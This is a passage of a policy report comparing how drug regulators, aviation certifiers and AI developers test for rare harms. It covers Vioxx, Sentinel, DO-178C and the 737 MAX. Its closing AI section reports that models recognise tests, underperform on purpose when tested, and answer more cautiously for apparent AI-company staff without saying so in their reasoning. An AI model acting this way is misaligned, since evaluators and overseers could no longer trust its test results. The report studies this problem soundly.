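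Merck and the FDA both had the trial data. The FDA could ask for further safety studies but generally could not order them once a drug was approved, and it had to negotiate label changes. It added heart attack information to the label about 18 months after VIGOR was published, but not in the "Warnings" section. Graham testified that this had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

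Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, had looked for independent data in the medical records of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. His study covered 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx (KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*), and took nearly three years. In August 2004 Graham and colleagues reported that the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on its main competitor, Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on the low dose.

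Graham told a Senate committee that managers had pressed for changes to the study's conclusions, and that one called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September. Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx. The decisive evidence came from a Merck trial of whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients who took Vioxx for longer than 18 months had twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes of those who took a placebo. Because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. According to News On 6, Merck's president said that the company acted within four days of learning the result.

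### How many people Vioxx harmed

Grassley (2004), the senator who chaired the hearing, said that about 20 million Americans had reportedly taken Vioxx. Graham estimated from the Kaiser study that the drug had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Using the risks from VIGOR and the later placebo trial, he put the number at 88,000 to 139,000 people, and thought that 30 to 40 per cent of them had died.

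The two estimates differ mainly because they compare Vioxx with different things. If Celebrex also raises the risk of heart attacks, the lower figure is too low. If naproxen protected even slightly against them, the figures that rely on VIGOR are too high. Together, the estimates imply that Vioxx harmed between one in 700 and one in 140 of its American users, a higher rate than many monitoring systems are built to detect. The harm went unnoticed in the spontaneous reports because heart attacks are common.

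Graham blamed the FDA's structure, because the office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it and could not easily admit a mistake. He also objected that the agency treated a drug as safe until it was 95 per cent certain that the drug was unsafe, and compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when there is an 80 per cent chance of rain.

The first criticism is stronger than the second. A 95 per cent test limits how often chance alone will produce an alarm, but does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous. Without such a limit, false alarms would overwhelm a regulator that checks thousands of combinations of drugs and side effects. But Graham was right that the harm waiting could cause should affect how much evidence a regulator demands. Millions of people were taking Vioxx, and other painkillers were available, so the FDA could reasonably have acted on less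 evidence.

### The American law of 2007

Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The act let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval, and require safety programmes for risky drugs. It also required the agency to build a monitoring system covering at least 100 million patients.

Companies have often been slow to finish the studies. Researchers who looked at studies dating from 2009 and 2010 found that companies had completed 54 per cent after five to six years and had not started 20 per cent, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. FDA officials objected that the researchers had mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justified delays. For the 2024 financial year, the FDA classed 70 per cent of its open requirements (1,147 of 1,636) as "on time", RAPS reported. Researchers who checked the original deadlines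 for required studies in children found that companies had met only 24 per cent of those due by the end of 2024.

The required safety study of the autoimmune drug Tavneos is far behind schedule. It was supposed to examine liver damage, among other things. Before it could, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, Hilzenrath reports. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw approval. The manufacturer, Amgen, had declined to withdraw the drug voluntarily (Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies*).

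### Safety programmes that nobody could evaluate

The safety programmes are called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies, or REMS. The mildest require only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. For the riskiest drugs, the FDA can require that doctors have special training, that only certified pharmacies dispense the drug, or that patients have regular blood tests or join a register. The company must write the programme, carry it out and report on whether it works, so REMS are largely management-based rules.

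The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013) examined 49 of these programmes. FDA reviewers had judged that seven met all their goals and 21 did not. They could not tell for 17 and gave no verdict on four. Only one of the 19 strictest programmes met all its goals. Nearly half of the companies' reports lacked information the FDA had asked for, and the agency had no power to punish companies for leaving it out.

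Even complete reports might not have shown whether patients were safer. The FDA asked all 49 companies for surveys of what patients or doctors knew about the risks, but nobody had validated this knowledge as a surrogate endpoint for safety. Some surveys were also too small or reached unrepresentative patients. The law required the FDA to evaluate at least one of the strictest programmes each year, but by the end of 2011 it had evaluated only one, for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The agency found it hard to measure that programme's effect because it lacked data from before the programme began.

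These findings from the programme's first years show that the FDA could not tell whether most REMS worked, not that they failed. A programme can prevent many injuries even if awareness is imperfect.

### Searching insurance records

Sentinel, the monitoring system that Congress ordered, addresses the biggest gap in spontaneous reports. It was running at full scale by 2016 and uses insurance records, which show who collected a prescription and who later went to hospital. Analysts can therefore calculate the rate of hospital visits among people who took a drug and compare it with the rate among similar people who took another. Insurers keep their own records, run the FDA's standard programs on them and send the totals to the agency.

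If a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 to 1.5 per cent, records on 100,000 users should show about 1,500 heart attacks in a year instead of 1,000. Chance would almost never produce that difference. But it could still arise because doctors gave the drug to sicker patients, and adding more patients to the study wouldn't remove that bias.

Insurance records were also designed for paying bills, and *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* says they often lack the clinical detail needed to identify a side effect, or information on other possible causes, such as a patient's health before treatment. From 2016 to 2024 the FDA judged Sentinel's routine tools insufficient for 333 of the 579 safety concerns it considered. In such cases the agency may have to order a study from the company, with the delays already described.

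The FDA counts 784 Sentinel analyses completed since 2016, which contributed to 12 label changes, four safety announcements and one withdrawal, among other uses. An analysis that clears a useful drug is also valuable, so the low number of warnings does not mean the system has failed. The count does not measure how many injuries Sentinel prevented.

### Europe's separate safety committee

The European Union's reforms took effect in July 2012. A company that applies to sell a new medicine must submit a risk-management plan. The plan sets out the known and suspected risks, what is still unknown (such as the effects in pregnancy), and how the company will investigate and reduce each risk. Regulators can make further studies a condition of the licence, and patients everywhere in the EU can report side effects directly.

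The reforms also created the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which includes experts from every member state and representatives of patients and health professionals. It assesses safety problems separately from the committee that recommends new medicines for approval. This separation partly answers Graham's complaint about the FDA, though other bodies make the final decisions on the safety committee's recommendations.

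Evaluations of these reforms have mostly counted work done. The European Commission's 2016 report on the first years, for example, covered the number of plans reviewed and signals assessed. Individual cases are better evidence of whether the measures protected patients. In 2013 European regulators restricted hydroxyethyl starch, a drip that hospitals used to replace lost blood volume, because it could damage the kidneys and increase deaths in critically ill patients. They also required companies to study how hospitals were using it. The studies found that doctors were still giving it to patients who should not have had it. Regulators tightened the restrictions in 2018 and ordered another study. It found the same problem, and they suspended the product in 2022.

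Similarly, in 2014 European regulators strengthened warnings about the epilepsy drug valproate, which can seriously harm an unborn child. By 2018 they had concluded that the warnings were not working well enough and imposed a pregnancy prevention programme. In both cases the EU system found out whether doctors had changed what they did, which the early REMS programmes mostly did not do. EU regulators took nine years to act fully on what they found about hydroxyethyl starch.

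### Have the new powers found harms sooner?

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new warning of the most serious kind or an FDA safety announcement. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three drugs were withdrawn, and some of the announcements concerned fairly minor risks. Events were about twice as common for drugs with accelerated approval.

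It is hard to say whether 32 per cent is too high, because a regulator that never looked for side effects would have a rate of zero. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher at Johns Hopkins, called the right level "the million-dollar question" in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the 2007 law. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 34 of 164 earlier drugs (21 per cent) and 57 of 396 later ones (14 per cent). After accounting for differences between the drugs, there was no statistically significant change in the time to the first action.

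Among drugs that had an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. This median leaves out drugs whose problems took longer to emerge or went unnoticed. Fewer actions could mean safer drugs or less vigilance. The law may well have helped, but these figures are weak evidence that it did.

### Rare clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

The European Union authorised AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine on 29 January 2021. The main trials had included about 24,000 people, half of whom received the vaccine. In March, doctors in several countries began to report an unusual illness in recently vaccinated people. Patients had blood clots in places such as the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The illness turned out to affect very roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000. At that rate, there was an 89 per cent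 chance that no cases would occur among the people vaccinated in the trials.

By 15 March, German regulators had received seven reports of clots in the brain's veins after about 1.6 million vaccinations. They expected about one case in the two weeks after vaccination, based on the normal rate of the illness. If that expectation was right, seven or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 12,000 times. Across the EU and the United Kingdom, the European Medicines Agency expected 1.35 cases in people under 50 and found 12. On 7 April the agency concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect.

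Health services had recorded how many people they vaccinated, so regulators could compare actual cases with expected ones instead of relying on shares of reports. Researchers had worked out the normal rates of many illnesses in preparation for the vaccines. Under-reporting was also less of a problem, because missing cases can only lower the count. A count well above the expected number is therefore alarming even if it is incomplete. The expected number could have been too low, because doctors sometimes fail to diagnose these clots, but probably not by a factor of seven or more.

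The combination of clots and low platelets was also odd enough for doctors to notice, and it usually appeared within a few weeks of vaccination. Having several national regulators also helped. Britain had given about 11 million doses by mid-March, with only five reports of clots in the brain's veins with low platelets. It had started with older people, who turned out to be at lower risk. Germany had initially restricted the vaccine to people under 65, and saw the problem after far fewer doses. A regulator that looked only at the British average might have taken longer to find it.

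Many governments then restricted the vaccine to older people, for whom Covid-19 was more dangerous and the clots were rarer, and offered younger people other vaccines.

### Changes to American monitoring in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. The new system publishes reports as they come in, whereas the FDA updated the old drug database quarterly. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) describes more than 32 million reports that the public can now search without specialist software. Outsiders may spot problems sooner, but they still can't see how many people took each product, and faster publication may make it easier for a news story to prompt reports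 that then seem to support it.

The FDA also plans to rebuild Sentinel so that the data sit on one central platform and FDA staff analyse them directly, with less outside help. This could make urgent questions quicker to answer. According to a contract notice carried by FedOps, current safety work could be delayed if existing support lapsed during the transition. In March 2026 the FDA awarded a temporary contract to Harvard Pilgrim Health Care to keep Sentinel running (Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services for FDA Center for Drug* (2026)).

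The FDA has also been removing some precautions. In 2025 it ended the REMS for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously reduce white blood cells. The programme had required pharmacies to have proof of a recent blood test, and the FDA decided that it was no longer necessary and that it made a valuable drug harder to get. Citeline reports that the agency has asked for warnings about suicidal thoughts to be removed from the labels of popular obesity drugs, after a review found no increased risk. Monitoring is more useful if it can also show that a drug is safer than thought, since a mistaken warning may put people off a treatment that would help them.

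Meanwhile, monitoring may need to detect more harms after drugs are sold. The FDA approved more than two-thirds of its new drugs in 2024 on the basis of a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026).

### When monitoring can replace a test beforehand

Monitoring needs a count of the people exposed and a reliable estimate of how many would have fallen ill anyway. For three decades, doctors gave pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women with a type of vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug, but none of the mothers of 32 healthy women had. Eight patients were enough to reveal the danger because the normal rate of this cancer was extremely low, close to zero. The danger would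 have gone unnoticed if the drug had caused a common cancer.

Somebody other than the seller also has to hold the data and be free to publish what they find. In the Vioxx case, Kaiser held the data, but Graham's superiors had not cleared the full study for publication when Merck withdrew the drug. A regulator that depends on a company's own study may wait years for it, as happened with Tavneos.

Even fast and independent monitoring does little good if the harm cannot be stopped once it is found. When people stopped taking Vioxx, most of the danger to them ended. Ending the use of diethylstilbestrol protected future pregnancies, but millions of people had already been exposed before birth, and the cancers took 15 years or more to appear. Monitoring would be an even weaker safeguard against a laboratory virus that had begun to spread.

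Where harm is delayed or permanent, a regulator can limit how many people are exposed while the evidence accumulates. If a side effect harms one user in 1,000, selling a drug to 10,000 people in its first year would injure about ten of them, compared with 1,000 if a million people took it. Ten cases of an unusual illness are probably enough to raise concern. But the other 990,000 patients would have to wait, usually for a medicine that turns out to be safe. A first year is also too short to reveal a harm like the one from diethylstilbestrol.

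## Aircraft software and failure rates too low to test

A side effect that harms one patient in 1,000 will show up once enough people take the medicine. Aviation regulators want fatal software failures to be so rare that nobody would expect one in the combined working lives of all aircraft of the same type. No practical test can confirm a rate that low, so regulators instead check how carefully companies develop the software. This approach seemed to work very well until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

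### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

Regulators classify each way an aircraft's systems could fail by the harm it would do. A "catastrophic" failure condition would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable", which the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is.

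The figure of one in a billion per flight hour dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused 10 per cent of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate, one per billion hours.

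Fleets have since grown. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, will fly 90 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time, but 100 such conditions would cause about nine catastrophes. The target therefore works only if most conditions are well below the limit. The FAA treats the number as an aid to engineering judgement and has kept it because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

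By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that software meets the target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine running day and night, or 340 years on 1,000 machines. Strictly, testing would have to start again after any change to the software.

### The 1993 case against relying on tests

Engineers normally fix the errors they find, so they might hope to predict a program's later reliability from its improvement so far. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If such trends continued until each program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour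 flight, finding the last bug that needed fixing would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the most frequent errors appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a military-style command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

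Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. An observer who finishes the test confident that the software will run a billion hours without a failure must therefore have been confident before the test began.

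The developer's past success adds little to that confidence because there are too few past projects. Even if all ten earlier programs met the target, a similar calculation gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this helps. But confidence in the software then depends on whether the simulation resembles real flight and whether the test can recognise a wrong answer.

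### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Aircraft often carry several copies of a critical computer in case one breaks. Copies of a program share its errors, so some engineers proposed having separate teams write different versions and using the output that most versions agree on.

Suppose that three versions of the software each fail once in a million runs, and that the system fails if two fail together. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, the system would then fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

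Experiments suggest that different versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independent failures would produce. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then has a failure rate of one in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but in this example they fail together once in 10,000.

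Failures shared by two versions are also too rare to measure by testing. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably never reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that using different versions improves reliability, but nobody can show that the improvement is large enough.

### Checking the work instead

Regulators knew about this difficulty. *Design for Validation* quotes a senior British official admitting that the aviation authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The committee behind the main software standard, DO-178, had looked for ways to estimate the chance of remaining errors. Littlewood and Strigini report that it decided none was trustworthy enough for certification.

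The standard, first published in 1982 and now called DO-178C, instead sets objectives for planning, reviewing and testing software. When a failure would have worse consequences, the developer must meet more objectives, and someone independent of the development team must check more of them. The counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, and the code coverage requirements come from Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*.

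| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Independently checked | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program checks whether an aircraft's wheels are on the ground and whether the pilot has closed the throttle. If both are true, it raises the panels that slow the aircraft after landing. At level C, the tests must run every line of the program. At level B, they must also include a case where the program decides to raise the panels and one where it decides not to. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

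In this report's terms, DO-178C is mainly a process-based rule, though developers may propose other ways to meet an objective. The number of objectives met serves as a surrogate for safety, but nobody has validated it. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level B covers software whose failure could be hazardous. A catastrophic failure must be 100 times rarer than a hazardous one, but level A has only two more objectives than level B, along with 12 more independent checks and stricter test coverage. Andy German, who examined aircraft code with automated tools, reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels.

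### A good record that nobody can fully explain

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reports that nobody had yet attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying much safer. Warning systems that depend on it had nearly eliminated accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, once the cause of half of all aviation deaths.

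Rushby, a computer scientist, thought the standard probably deserved some of the credit, but so did many other features of the industry. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings shape later rules. Airliners resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, which gives a slow-moving committee time to keep up. Most suppliers had long experience, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus worked closely with them. Rushby worried that outsourcing was weakening some of these protections.

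It is also unclear why more checks for correctness should make failures rarer. Rushby's answer is that they raise the chance that the software is "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The chance of a failure is then at most

P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)

Rushby guessed from known incidents that recent aircraft software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If extensive testing of the whole aircraft keeps the second term below one in 1,000, a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000 at level A is enough to explain that rate. These rough figures suggest that the software can have an excellent record and still be 100 times less reliable than the target.

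Some engineers defended DO-178 on the grounds that such low failure rates are impossible to measure. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because one kind of proof isn't adequate just because another is impossible. They complained that, after two decades, the industry still had little hard evidence of how well its recommended practices worked. In *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby says it would be worth knowing why certification works before changing it or extending it to other fields.

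### Correct software can be unsafe

Rushby found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming mistakes. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw in wind and rain. Its software was designed to keep the braking panels and reverse thrust off until it detected that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. The aircraft touched down on one side first, so the software waited about nine seconds before allowing either. The aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died. The software met its requirements, so whether this was a software failure depends on the definition.

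DO-178C isn't meant to catch this kind of mistake. As Holloway explains, the standard is based on the assumption that a separate safety analysis has already identified every requirement the software must meet to be safe. If that is true, correct software is safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon 2018), a study for the FAA, lists this reliance on a separate safety process first among its observations about the standard.

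### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in some of these conditions. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing at first designed MCAS to move the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when a second kind of sensor also detected unusual forces. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second sensor requirement so that MCAS would work at lower speeds. Boeing still classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Safety rules allow a major failure up to about once every 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and allow a single fault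 to cause it.

That classification depended on pilots recognising the problem quickly and correcting it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots reacted to an unwanted activation, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that might cause one. In the accidents, the bad sensor also set off several warnings, and MCAS activated again after the pilots countered it. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

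The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies however unlikely the failure is. It did not protect the 737 MAX, because Boeing's own judgement of the severity determined whether the rule applied. Europe's output floor for banks has a similar weakness, since it depends partly on the estimates it is meant to guard against.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Rushby had reported the argument that insiders know their systems better than outside reviewers and that delegation allows more people to do the checking. But these employees also depend on the company for their jobs, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on the factories. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

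The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They did not report everything that had happened, and the aircraft flew again the next morning and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then told pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

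Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the aircraft in the 22 months before the second crash. Even if all had flown nonstop for that whole period, they would have flown only about 6 million hours. Two crashes in 6 million hours is a rate more than 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

The revised MCAS software compares both sensors, does not activate if they disagree, and activates only once each time the nose rises too high. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

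### What changed after 2020

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who check designs for the agency. The FAA must approve those employees individually and review a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating a decision on a critical design feature. In 2024 the FAA added a management-based rule that requires large aircraft manufacturers to run their own safety management systems.

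The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out an instruction from Congress to document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. If a safety analysis relies on pilots, the manufacturer should verify that they will receive a warning, recognise it and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator. If pilots may not respond as expected, the manufacturer must work out what would happen and what to redesign.

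This addresses the main mistake in the MCAS analysis, but much still depends on judgement. The FAA says that calculating the probability of pilot error is "not currently considered feasible". Once specialists judge that a warning is recognisable and the workload manageable, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will succeed. A more cautious rule would require a design to tolerate a slow or mistaken pilot response whenever the result could be catastrophic.

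### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is a poor fit for machine learning. Developers have to trace code back to requirements, but nobody can say which requirement a given number in a neural network serves. Test coverage also means little, because most of a network's code multiplies and adds, with few decisions. A single test can therefore run nearly every line, whatever the network has learned.

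The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on "learning assurance" in 2024. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test how well the system performs on examples it was not trained on. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet more autonomous ones. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use.

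These steps do not make the one-in-a-billion target easier to test. If a network helps to land an aircraft, 30,000 representative test landings without a failure could show that it fails less than once in 10,000 landings. That may be good enough for a system that advises a pilot, but not for one that could cause a crash by itself.

Engineers can use a less reliable system by adding a simple monitor that checks the system's outputs against safety limits and disconnects the system if they exceed those limits. Rushby recommended monitors for conventional software, before regulators had to deal with neural networks. A monitor avoids the problem with multiple versions, because a perfect monitor catches every dangerous output however hard the input is. If the main system fails once in 10,000 landings and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the chance of an uncaught failure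 is at most about one in 10 million per landing.

A monitor can also disconnect a system that is working properly, and its designers still have to choose the right limits. In both 737 MAX crashes, the two sensors disagreed widely, so a simple comparison of their readings would have revealed the fault, but Boeing had not designed MCAS to make one.

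## What safety tests of frontier AI measure

Engineers testing a neural network that helps to land aircraft know its task and can define the conditions it will face. Developers of frontier AI can't, because people use the same model to write software, plan holidays and ask about viruses. Developers still test their models before release, and companies and governments rely partly on the results to decide what to release. Each test measures a substitute for the harm itself, much like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, and nobody has validated any of these substitutes for catastrophic harm.

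### Four kinds of test

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give the model a task that an attacker would need to do. Some of these tasks involve troubleshooting virus experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94 per cent of experts on one such test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking, the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text.

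Behaviour tests examine how a model acts in an invented situation, such as a task that it cannot complete honestly. Testers watch whether it cheats, deceives someone or breaks a rule. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

| Test | Harm it stands for | Unproven step |
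|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | An attack carried out with the model's help | A person could turn the model's ability into a successful attack |
| Behaviour test | Serious harm from the model's own actions | The model would act the same way in real use |
| Red-teaming | An attacker getting past the safeguards | The testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers |
| Uplift study | More people able to carry out an attack | Volunteers doing harmless tasks resemble attackers doing real ones |

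A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how much access they have. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm, but researchers cannot legally or ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they often use harmless tasks instead.

### From written answers to laboratory work

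Uplift studies from 2023 to 2026 found anything from no significant effect to a fourfold gain, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Some of the variation probably reflects differences in the participants' tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

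*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The tasks were modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

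The AI may still have helped. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was larger in the AI group. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

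The trial is good evidence that gains on written tasks can greatly overstate gains in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the current danger, because it used models from mid-2025 and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Smaller trials can establish even less. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which 20 participants planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's new model Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. Reflection used the result to assess the risk of releasing Beam. It acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model offered "material bio uplift". A study this small cannot support that conclusion. If a model raised novices' chance of success from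 10 to 30 per cent, two groups of ten would average one and three successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Many test scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found recurring problems in what they were meant to measure, which tasks they used and how they scored the answers. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

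If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed. Benchmarks of the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly, and some pairs tended to rank models in opposite orders. The benchmarks' scoring format was a better predictor of agreement than the concept they were supposed to measure.

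In one widely used test of bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Accuracy on this test correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

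Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks may mean that safety has many separate parts, rather than that the benchmarks are badly made. They also left out tests with more than one exchange, so their results do not cover long hacking exercises. Even so, a good score on one safety benchmark is weak evidence that a model would do well on another with the same label, let alone that it is safe in use.

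### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models have performed below their ability when tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that this might explain a dip in the measured uplift from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

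In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to spot. A small average effect may hardly change an ordinary test score, but it could matter a great deal when testers are looking for rare behaviour.

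### What an average score hides

A model can also do well on average and still be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

For safety, rare failures often matter more than average behaviour. Suppose a model acts safely in 99.9 per cent of risky situations. A test of 500 such situations would have a 61 per cent chance of finding no unsafe action, but the model would act unsafely about 1,000 times in a million such situations.

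Some faults may not affect a model's average score at all. Bengio and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

### The hacking tests that reached real companies

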